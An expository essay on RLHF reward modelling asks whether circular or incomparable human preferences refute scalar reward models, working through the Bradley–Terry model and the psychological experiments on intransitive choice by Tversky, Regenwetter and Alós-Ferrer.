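# Intransitive and incomparable human judgments as evidence against scalar reward models

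## What does a scalar reward model assume about human judgment?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using a reward learned from human judgments. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as clarity or tact. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to give any answer a single number, or scalar, so researchers call it a scalar reward model. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that get high numbers.

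A scalar reward model gives each answer a single number, which puts the answers in order. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the third cannot also rank above the first, but human judgments may not fit such an order. Critics of scalar rewards point to people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (a preference cycle), and to pairs of options that people cannot rank at all. How much these judgments count against a scalar reward model depends on the model's assumptions, some of which are much stronger than others.

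### From compared pairs to a trained model

RLHF begins with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from example answers. The method draws on economics, philosophy and optimal control, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from their convergence. In an example from *Lecture 2* of Lambert's accompanying course, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and the atmosphere and ends with "it's basically just physics". An annotator picks the first. The dataset records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, usually without a reason for the choice or a measure of how much better the chosen answer was.

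The reward model is commonly a language model with one extra layer on top, which turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a number. Training adjusts the model until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The trained model can then score answers that no person has compared, which the next stage depends on.

In the last stage the reward model stays fixed and the language model changes. Researchers here speak of the language model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

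$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange answers that happen to score well under an imperfect reward model, and it would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer.

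*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the field by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), sets out the exact solution to this problem. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy produces three answers equally often, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. After training, their shares are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If $\beta$ is halved, the top answer's share rises to 87 per cent. The result therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as on their order.

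In *Lecture 8* of the same course (2026), Lambert assigns verifiable rewards to tasks with a correct answer, such as a mathematics problem or a program that must pass a test, and human preferences to tasks with no right answer. In AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. Lambert calls the balance between human and AI feedback an open question in the field.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

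Turning choices into numbers takes some assumption about how the two are connected. The standard one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons, and it suits sports teams as well as it suits texts. Give each item a positive strength $p$, and let the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ be $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. If one writes each strength as $p=e^{r}$, so that $r$ may be any number, the rule becomes

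$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "preferred to". Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, equal the difference between their rewards.

Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, so the model predicts that a judge prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(1)=0.73$. B's reward is also 1 higher than C's, which gives 0.73 again. A's reward is 2 higher than C's, which gives $\sigma(2)=0.88$. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same predictions, since only differences enter the formula. The probabilities for A against B and B against C also determine the probability for A against C.

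To find the rewards, developers minimise a loss that is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice the annotator made:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected answer. If an annotator picks A over C in the example, the loss is 0.13; if the annotator picks C, it is 2.13, and training moves the two rewards closer together. When the data really do come from a Bradley–Terry model, this procedure recovers the true scores given enough comparisons, a result for which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a long line of statistical work. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains the policy on the compared pairs without a separate reward model, keeps the same formula inside its loss, so it inherits the same assumptions.

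Reward modelling applies the Bradley-Terry formula to unusually sparse data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from different language models. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, the items compared are individual answers, and each is compared only once, with one other answer. The reward model has to infer all other comparisons from similarities between texts. Such a dataset also cannot contain a cycle among three particular answers, because nobody has compared all three pairs.

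### What each assumption demands

Textbooks tend to list the assumptions side by side. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitive preferences, a single scalar reward, probabilities that depend only on reward differences, and independence across pairs with no annotator effects, and adds that real data often violate them. For an argument about cycles, it matters which assumption fails, because some are much easier to give up than others.

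The most basic assumption of a scalar reward model is that any two answers are comparable, meaning that either one is better or they are equally good. Economists call this completeness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived a single utility function in 1947 from axioms that include completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Lambert says that RLHF relies on their theorem to justify a scalar reward, but that essentially none of its conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing and have many dimensions. A judge who sincerely rejects "better", "worse" and "equally good" for some pair would be a counterexample to completeness, but few interfaces could record that judgment. The eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models had no midpoint, so judges had to favour one answer. A five-point scale with a tie in the centre lets judges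 favour neither, but it doesn't distinguish "equally good" from "I can't rank these".

A stronger assumption is that majority choices form an ordering. Because choices vary between people and occasions, this assumption concerns how often judges choose each option. Its usual form is weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if judges choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then they choose A over C at least half the time. If judges instead choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each more than half the time, their preferences form a cycle and violate this condition. To represent the cycle, scalar rewards would have to satisfy $r_A>r_B>r_C>r_A$, which is impossible.

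That argument does not depend on the particular shape of $\sigma$. The link function is the curve that turns a reward difference into a probability, and the contradiction arises for every link that gives the higher-scoring answer more than half the votes. For example, the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model replaces $\sigma$ with the cumulative normal curve, and it also rules out cycles. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.73, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.89, while Bradley–Terry predicts 0.88. An experiment would need a great many votes to tell the two models apart.

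Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are differences of scores, which is a much stronger assumption than an ordering. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds of preferring each answer to the next sum to zero around every loop of answers. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The table applies this test to two other patterns.

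| A over B | B over C | A over C | Log-odds summed round the loop | Majority ordering | Exact Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0 | A, B, C | yes |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.9 | A, B, C | no |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.1 | none | no |

In the middle row, the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong even though the ordering is intact. A different link function that flattens out for large reward differences would fit those frequencies with the same rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Only the bottom row contains a preference cycle, which changing the link function cannot fix. Showing that Bradley–Terry fits a dataset badly therefore does not show that a scalar reward is impossible.

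Three votes, one on each pair of options, cannot establish whether human judgments follow an ordering. If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true and the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the votes will still form a cycle by chance about one time in eight. If all three rewards are equal, they will form one a quarter of the time. Evidence against an ordering has to come from repeated choices or from enough votes to estimate the choice frequencies for each pair.

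The remaining assumption is that one score serves all annotators. In Sun and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley–Terry model, each answer has a fixed utility. An annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two utilities and picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, independently from one comparison to the next, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each choice. The model therefore allows annotators to disagree, but only through random variation around a utility they all share.

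Systematic disagreement would refute this. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators always prefer the brief answer and 30 per cent always prefer the thorough one. The model fits the pooled votes perfectly with a reward gap of 0.85. The problem shows up only in records that link choices to annotators. Someone who chose the thorough answer on ten prompts will choose it on the eleventh, which the shared reward cannot predict. Even knowing that such groups exist is not enough to tell what each group prefers. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the distribution of preferences among annotators who differ, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed.

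### Fitting the model to a cycle

Developers fit Bradley–Terry rewards whether or not the conditions hold. To see what the fit produces when they fail, suppose judges' preferences form a symmetric cycle: they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. Suppose also that the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair.

An exact fit would need a reward gap of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A. These gaps would add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero because each reward is added once and subtracted once. If the three gaps are equal, they must therefore all be zero, which makes every predicted probability $\sigma(0)=1/2$ when the true frequency is two thirds. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the same contradiction in an appendix on the model's "canonical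 violation".

The fitted model gives all three answers the same reward and so predicts 0.5 for every comparison. When the loss is at its minimum, the model's predicted number of wins for each answer matches the actual number. A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 of those with C, which add up to 1, and the totals for B and C are the same. Equal rewards also predict 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for each answer. Because the loss is convex in the reward differences and has only one minimum, the three rewards must be equal, though their shared value can be anything.

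The equal rewards don't record the cycle. They would be the same if A always beat B, B always beat C and C always beat A, or if everybody found the three answers equally good. Training on these rewards leaves the relative probabilities of the three answers as they were in the reference policy. The misfit is also easy to overlook in the usual training statistics, where the average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the true frequencies.

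This result depends on the balanced data. If annotators had compared only A with B and B with C, the model would fit both pairs perfectly, with a gap of 0.69 each time. It would then predict that people prefer A to C with probability 0.80, when the true frequency is 0.33. Nothing in the dataset would reveal the error, and preference datasets are usually sparser than this one.

Researchers who work with scalar rewards acknowledge the limitation. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a theoretical study of when preference learning is consistent, states that no scalar reward model can perfectly capture cyclic preferences. It sets the problem aside, arguing that methods able to handle cycles "effectively abandon the reward modeling paradigm". General preference models, which score pairs of answers instead of single answers, are one such method.

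### Four ways for neither option to win

A scalar model also has to assign equal rewards when a person finds neither option better, even though people may mean different things when they say neither is better.

Indifference is the simple case, in which the options are equally good. A shopper facing two identical cartons of milk is indifferent between them, and a ten-cent discount on either would be enough to make the shopper choose it.

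Two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. For example, someone choosing between a job abroad and staying near an ailing parent may find that neither is better. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make the job the better choice. When the higher salary doesn't do so, that is the usual sign that the options are not equally good.

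Two values are incommensurable if they cannot be measured on a common scale. Options involving those values may still be comparable. For example, there may be no exchange rate between friendship and money, but hardly anyone would miss a close friend's wedding for ten minutes of overtime pay.

The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes parity as a fourth relation beside "better", "worse" and "equal". Options on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. A diner may compare a very good noodle bar with a very good bistro in detail as places for dinner and conclude that neither is better. Slightly fresher bread at the bistro would not change the verdict. This resembles the case of the ailing parent on the surface, but Chang claims that the comparison here has succeeded and has a positive result. Philosophers dispute whether that result is distinct from incomparability or from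 a vague "better".

The most important distinction for a reward model is between indifference, which a small improvement to either answer breaks, and ties that remain after such an improvement. Suppose judges split evenly between answers A and B. An editor corrects a slip in A, and judges prefer the corrected version, A+, to A nine times in ten. If A and B had equal rewards, A+ should also beat B nine times in ten. If judges still split evenly between A+ and B, no scalar reward reproduces the pattern. The pattern also violates weak stochastic transitivity, because judges choose A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time, but A over A+ only one time in ten. This can happen even if no judge has circular preferences.

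Incommensurable values, by contrast, can be compatible with a scalar reward model. A person might have no common unit for honesty and kindness but still use both to rank every answer consistently. Numbers could then represent her ranking without measuring any quantity she has in mind. The lack of a common scale therefore does not show that a scalar reward cannot represent her judgments, unless her rankings also contain gaps or cycles.

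### The defence: an approximation that picks good answers

People who build reward models seldom claim that the Bradley–Terry formula describes human psychology. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" and says the field uses it because it worked in early RLHF and remained in use. It is practical because the loss takes three lines of code and the trained model can score answers nobody has compared.

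Sun and colleagues support this defence by proving that if a true utility exists and is smooth enough, a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss approaches it, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows. They then argue that developers don't need this much. To find good answers, a reward model only has to put any two answers in the same order as the true utility does, a property they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true utility has this property, however wrong the resulting probabilities are. They assume only that annotators choose correctly at least half the time, and more reliably when the gap in utility is wider. Both the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's model meet this condition.

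They also train a simpler reward model to show that the formula is dispensable. This classifier takes each answer on its own and learns to predict whether it won its comparison. They compare it with the Bradley–Terry model in more than 12,000 experimental runs, with six base language models and two datasets, and present it as an effective alternative. If rewards trained with a different objective can serve the same purpose, the success of reward models probably doesn't depend on the exact shape of the link.

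This reply to complaints about the link function seems right, at least where developers generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Only the order of the rewards matters there, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 select the same answer as rewards of 4, 1 and 0. But the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, with its KL penalty, also depends on the gaps between rewards. If $\beta$ is 1 and the three answers start out equally likely, the top answer ends up with 67 per cent of the probability under the first set of rewards and 94 per cent under the second.

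A reward model that orders judges' choices correctly may also fail to order the options by merit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* studies judges who partly fall back on a default, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. Choices shaped by such a default can pass the loop test, and the fitted reward then includes the default. Where the default outweighs what the judges would conclude on reflection, the reward ranks the pair the wrong way round, and no inconsistency in the choices reveals the error.

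Cycles raise a different difficulty for the order-only defence, which assumes that a true utility fixes the order. Sun and colleagues say openly that they set out to explain under what assumptions the model could be correct, and leave the counterexamples to others. Some cycles do little harm. If A beats each of B, C and D two times in three, and only B, C and D form a symmetric cycle, a model fitted to balanced data still ranks A first, so a developer who wants the best answer gets it. But when the three best answers form a cycle, every ranking of them contradicts at least one majority. Suppose these answers are A, B and C, and that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB then each agree with five votes in nine. The votes give no reason to choose among these rankings, so there is no correct order for a reward model to preserve.

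## Do individual people prefer in circles?

A single judge whose preferences ran in a circle would be the clearest counterexample to a scalar reward model, because disagreement between annotators could not explain the circle. Psychologists and economists have looked for such people since the 1950s, mostly by asking them to choose between gambles. But people often choose differently when they face the same choice twice, so a circle in someone's choices may come from a slip or a change of mind.

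Before then, researchers could set aside choices that didn't fit. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes a 1930 experiment by Louis Thurstone, the psychologist behind the 1927 model of choice. Thurstone offered a woman more than 200 combinations of goods such as hats and shoes, and used her choices to draw curves through combinations she would like equally well. He discounted some anomalous choices to make the curves regular.

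### Marriage partners with three attributes

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) used such choices to argue that in many economic situations no utility function reflects people's preferences even approximately, because utility requires transitivity. In his experiment, participants chose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth.

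One person's preferences can form a circle with only three attributes. Suppose three potential partners rank, from best to worst, ABC on intelligence, BCA on looks and CAB on wealth. Someone who picks whichever partner wins on more attributes will choose A over B (on intelligence and wealth), B over C (on intelligence and looks) and C over A (on looks and wealth). This person would choose the same way every time, without any mistake or change of mind.

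May's experiment left open whether any individual really chooses in circles. According to *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023), his circles appeared in the participants' pooled choices, and a group can produce such circles even if each member is consistent. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) lists May's experiment among studies that count circular choices across respondents, who typically compare each pair only once. Single choices on three pairs often form a circle by chance, so such a count is weak evidence about preferences.

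### How ignoring small differences leads to a circle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, counted May's experiment among those that had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. He set out to produce a violation, to learn whether reliable circles can occur and under what conditions. He left aside whether people are transitive in general. For his main experiment, he designed five gambles that each paid a prize or nothing.

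| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the table lowers the prize by 25 cents and raises the chance of winning by 1/24. The expected value, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning, rises slightly with each step.

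Now suppose that someone cares most about the chance of winning but ignores differences of 3/24 or less. When the chances are that close, this person takes the bigger prize. Gambles *a* and *b* differ by 1/24, so the person takes *a*. The same reasoning favours *b* over *c*, *c* over *d*, and *d* over *e*. But *a* and *e* differ by 4/24, which is too much to ignore, so the person takes *e*. These preferences form a circle of five gambles. Gambles *a*, *c* and *e* also form a circle, because the person prefers *a* to *c* and *c* to *e*, where each pair differs by only 2/24, but prefers *e* to *a*.

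The circle arises because "too close to matter" is not a transitive relation. At each step the person gives up a negligible chance of winning, but four negligible losses add up to one that the person cares about. Tversky calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder, and it can be sensible. In his example, an employer values intelligence most but knows that test scores are unreliable, and so treats candidates within three IQ points as equally bright and hires the more experienced one.

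### Tversky's experiments

Tversky showed each gamble on a card, with the prize written as a number and the chance of winning shown as the black part of a disc. Participants could compare prizes exactly but had to judge the chances by eye, which made small differences in chance easy to ignore. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who usually chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but preferred *e* to *a*. They returned once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. Tversky mixed in other gambles to keep them from remembering their earlier answers.

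One student chose *a* over *b* 75 per cent of the time, *b* over *c* 85 per cent, *c* over *d* 80 per cent and *d* over *e* 85 per cent, but chose *a* over *e* only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. All the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted, whereas random choices would have produced circles equally often in both directions.

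In an interview afterwards, another participant described almost exactly the threshold rule, which was to choose the bigger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they were far apart. Tversky asked whether this might make the choices intransitive, and the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The spacing of the gambles made a large difference. Tversky gave 36 other students the original gambles and two altered sets, one with wider gaps in chance and one with narrower gaps in prize. Thirteen students met his screening criterion on the original set, but only six did on the first altered set and eight on the second. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would meet that criterion with probability 5/32, so we would expect five or six of 36 students to meet it by chance. The altered sets therefore give little evidence of anything beyond chance.

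A second experiment asked 36 students to choose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept the 15 students whose first choices fitted the threshold rule and estimated how large a gap in ability each of them ignored. He then used those thresholds to construct new applicants and had the students choose three times between each pair. Weak stochastic transitivity was violated in 30.7 per cent of the triples of applicants. The threshold rule predicted 30.2 per cent, and transitive preferences with random variation predicted 19.9 per cent. Even students with transitive preferences would thus be expected to produce about two-thirds of the observed rate, because random variation has a large effect when there are only three choices per pair.

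Tversky's significance test for the gambles was flawed. Weak stochastic transitivity only requires choice frequencies to lie on the correct side of one half, and the standard test breaks down when the best-fitting frequencies lie on that boundary. Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985, and only one participant's violation remained significant. Even so, Regenwetter and colleagues count 110 later studies that cite Tversky as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusions over the other models it considered. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, say the controversy arose because Tversky's analysis did not allow each participant a different true order of preference.

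### Changing rankings without circular preferences

Regenwetter and colleagues also have a more basic objection to Tversky's view that inconsistency alone cannot explain a violation of weak stochastic transitivity. They argue that it can, if the person moves between several transitive rankings. This objection would stand even if every violation were statistically significant.

In their example, a professor meets a student three times a week and always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. The alumni centre (A) is nearest on Mondays, the business library (B) on Wednesdays and the coffee shop (C) on Fridays. Her ranking by distance is different each day.

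| Day | Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | ABC | yes | yes | no |
| Wednesday | BCA | no | yes | yes |
| Friday | CAB | yes | no | yes |
| Share of days | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Over the term, the professor chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although distances cannot form a cycle and her ranking on any given day is transitive. Her three rankings are the same as those of the marriage partners on intelligence, looks and wealth. The person who counts attributes uses all three rankings at once and always chooses A over B, while the professor uses one ranking at a time and chooses A over B only two times in three, so the two can be distinguished by how often they choose A over B.

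The general test follows from the table. No transitive ranking can have "yes" in all three columns, because that would be a circle. Nor can it have "no" in all three, because that would be the reverse circle. Each ranking therefore contributes one or two yeses. Now let a person move between rankings in any proportions, so that the probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. The average number of yeses must also lie between one and two:

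$$1\le P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)+P(C\succ A)\le 2.$$

If the person must always choose one option, $P(C\succ A)=1-P(A\succ C)$. Substituting this into the upper limit gives

$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)-P(A\succ C)\le 1,$$

which is the triangle inequality. The lower limit becomes $P(A\succ C)\le P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)$, which has the same form as the rule that one side of a triangle is no longer than the other two together.

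The professor's frequencies add up to exactly 2, the highest sum a mixture of transitive rankings can produce. If all three frequencies in a cycle exceed two thirds, their sum exceeds 2, so no such mixture can produce them. Someone who always counts attributes would have a sum of 3. Someone who follows Tversky's threshold rule but makes a mistake one time in ten would have a sum of 2.7 on gambles *a*, *c* and *e*.

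The triangle inequality can also fail without a majority cycle. Suppose another professor chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time, which leaves C over A at 30 per cent. The majority choices follow the order ABC, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2. With three options, the triangle inequalities allow two thirds of all possible combinations of frequencies, while weak stochastic transitivity allows three quarters. Transitivity can therefore be refuted even if people are allowed to change their minds.

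### Testing the data against changing rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students. Five gambles give 20 triangle inequalities, which together capture everything that a mixture of rankings implies. The student who so rarely chose *a* over *e* broke six of them, but none by much. The student's rates of choosing *a* over *c*, *c* over *e* and *e* over *a* add up to 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.15, which is 0.15 above the limit of 2. With 20 choices per pair, that excess is less than one standard error. Six of the eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly. Tversky had also picked these eight out of 18 for their apparent tendency towards circles, so one significant result could easily be chance.

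They then reanalysed 107 datasets from other experiments that pooled choices across participants. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, about as many as chance would produce. These datasets are weaker evidence about individuals, because the different rankings could belong to different people. Two earlier studies had collected many choices from each individual without screening them first. One found no significant violations among five people, and the other found four among twelve gray jays.

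Their own experiment repeated Tversky's with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles: his originals in current dollars, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals or sandwiches. Each student chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times. Of the 54 combinations of student and gamble set, two broke the limits significantly, and both came from the same student. A 5 per cent error rate would produce two or three such violations by chance.

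A high count of circular triples is poor evidence of circular preferences, and a lower count does not rule them out. Each student's choices on one set of gambles contain 200 triples, ten in each of the 20 rounds. Students whose choices fitted changing transitive rankings still had up to 55 circular triples, while the one student who broke the limits had 29 on one set and 46 on another.

These results are strong evidence that most people don't follow a threshold rule with only occasional slips, because that would produce sums near 2.7, which would be easy to detect. They are weaker evidence against people preferring in circles only some of the time. In simulations, the test rejected changing rankings in 77 per cent of cases where the true frequencies broke the limits. Those frequencies were sampled from the whole space of possibilities, and violations close to the limits are harder to detect.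 Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture including some circular preferences might fit the same data, but they favour the simpler explanation.

### Using response times to separate preference from noise

The triangle inequality also has a weakness, because it does not account for mistakes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe someone who always prefers A to B and B to C, but errs 5 per cent of the time on each of those pairs and 25 per cent of the time on A against C. The frequencies of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which exceeds the limit of 2 even though the person has a single transitive ranking.

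Choice frequencies alone cannot settle whether individual people prefer in circles, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also use response times, which psychologists have long found to be shorter when one option is clearly better. They assume that on each occasion a person feels some strength of preference, which is positive if it favours X and negative if it favours Y. Its sign determines the choice, and the larger its size, the faster the choice. They define the person's underlying preference as the average strength over all occasions.

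Suppose someone chooses X over Y 13 times out of 20. The average might still favour Y if the 13 choices came from slight leanings towards X and the other seven from strong leanings towards Y. In that case the choices of Y should be fast. To rule this out, sort the 20 choices from fastest to slowest and keep a running count for each option. If X never falls behind, strong leanings towards Y cannot be outweighing the leanings towards X. In symbols, with $V$ for the strength on a given occasion, the average is

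$$\mathbb{E}[V]=\int_0^\infty \big[P(V>s)-P(V<-s)\big]\,ds.$$

A time limit corresponds to a minimum strength $s$. If X never falls behind, the bracketed term is never negative, so the average cannot be in Y's favour. This holds for noise of any shape, if speed depends only on strength.

The professor's example shows how the method handles changing rankings. Suppose she gives her first, second and third places 2, 1 and 0 points each day. On Mondays and Fridays she prefers A to B by one point, and on Wednesdays she prefers B to A by two, so the average difference is zero. She chooses B faster than she chooses A, so B leads the running count at the start and the test does not report a preference for A. More generally, the differences in points around a circle add up to zero on any given day, so their averages also add up to zero and cannot all be positive. If the test reports a preference on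 every pair in a circle, changing rankings of this kind cannot be the cause.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing datasets of choices between gambles. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro collected one in 2015, varying how they displayed the gambles and whether participants had a four-second limit. Kalenscher and colleagues collected the other in 2010 from people in a brain scanner. In the table below, a loop is a sequence of three or more gambles that returns to its starting point.

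| | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Choices per pair | 12 in each of four conditions | 20 |
| Choices for which the test finds a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Loops with a preference on every pair | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops that are circular | 19% | 14% |
| Share of weak stochastic transitivity violations that the test confirms | 19% | 40% |

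The bottom two rows give percentages of different sets of loops. Of the loops in which the test could determine every preference, 19 or 14 per cent were circular. When the raw frequencies suggested a circle, the test confirmed it in 19 or 40 per cent of cases and left the cause open in the rest. The share of circular loops also varied widely between individuals, from none to half in Kalenscher and colleagues' data.

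Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that circular preferences are real and that their figures are a lower bound. This seems too strong, because their proof applies to true frequencies and true distributions of response times, while the datasets contain only 12 or 20 choices per pair. Suppose someone has no preference and tosses a coin for each of 12 choices. If the choices are counted in order of speed, there is about a 45 per cent chance that one option never falls behind the other. When this happens on all three pairs of a triple, the apparent preferences form a circle a quarter of the time. This calculation is rough, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues smooth the response times before they apply the test, but some of the circles they report could still come from small samples. To find out how many, one could compare their figures with what transitive but uncertain people would produce in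 equally small samples.

Common circles also run in different directions in the two datasets. A frequent one in Kalenscher and colleagues' data follows Tversky's pattern, in which people choose the bigger prize when the gambles are a small step apart and the better chance of winning when they are a large step apart. The most common one in the other dataset runs the opposite way. People give up $1.27 of prize for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, do so again, and then choose the first gamble over the third. People who ignore small differences in prize would choose this way, but random choice also produces circles in both directions.

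Other analyses find that at most about half of participants prefer in circles, and the number depends on the model. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that models with circular preferences best described seven of the 30 participants in one reanalysis of the Kalenscher data, while in another such a model fitted 14 of them well. In a separate experiment with gambles chosen to produce circles, Michael Birnbaum found evidence that seven of 22 people had circular preferences at least part of the time. Tversky's rule does not seem to be the general explanation, since Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder. Researchers still debate the mechanism. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares accounts in which people trade attributes off against each other with accounts in which they don't.

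Some people probably do prefer in circles among gambles that researchers have designed to produce circular preferences. Most people's choices fit transitive preferences that shift or contain errors, and no experiment has yet reliably measured how often circular preferences occur in ordinary choices.

### From gambles to judgments of text

An annotator could easily follow a threshold rule, such as choosing the clearer answer unless the other has at least two fewer minor factual errors. Suppose answer A is the clearest but contains two such errors, B is less clear and contains one, and C is the least clear and contains none. The annotator will choose A over B and B over C for clarity, but C over A for accuracy.

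Ignoring small differences isn't even necessary. Tversky also analysed people who compare options one attribute at a time and add up the advantages. Such a person prefers $x$ to $y$ when

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x_i)-u_i(y_i)\big)>0,$$

where $u_i$ is the value of an option on attribute $i$ and $\phi_i$ determines how much a difference on that attribute counts. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, these preferences are transitive across all possible options only if every $\phi_i$ is linear, so that a difference twice as large always counts exactly twice as much. Answers differ in accuracy, clarity, length, tone and much else, and it would be surprising if annotators weighed all of these in strict proportion.

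However, this only shows that circles are possible somewhere among all possible answers. Tversky had to space his gambles carefully to find them, and the answers that annotators compare do not come in evenly spaced chains. He also expected people to compare attribute by attribute when shown one attribute at a time, but to judge each option as a whole when shown one option at a time. The second method gives each option a single value, which rules out circles. Annotators usually see two answers side by side but have to read them one after the other, so it isn't clear which method they use. Results from other kinds of choice are mixed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite frequent violations of transitivity in choices between sound systems, flight plans and software packages, but weaker evidence for hypothetical medical treatments.

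The experiments would also be hard to repeat with text. They need many independent choices on the same pair. Tversky's participants were unsure whether he had repeated any pairs, but an annotator who reads the same two answers 20 times will remember them and probably repeat the earlier choice. Response times would mostly measure reading time.

Whether a person's preferences are truly circular also matters less for a scalar reward model than the debate among psychologists might suggest. The professor in Regenwetter and colleagues' example has transitive preferences every day, but her choices over a term violate weak stochastic transitivity, so no fixed scores for the three meeting places can reproduce them. Scores that depend on the day would. An annotator who cares most about accuracy in one session and brevity in the next poses the same problem, since a standard reward model receives only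 the prompt and the answer.

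## Can a group prefer in a circle when none of its members does?

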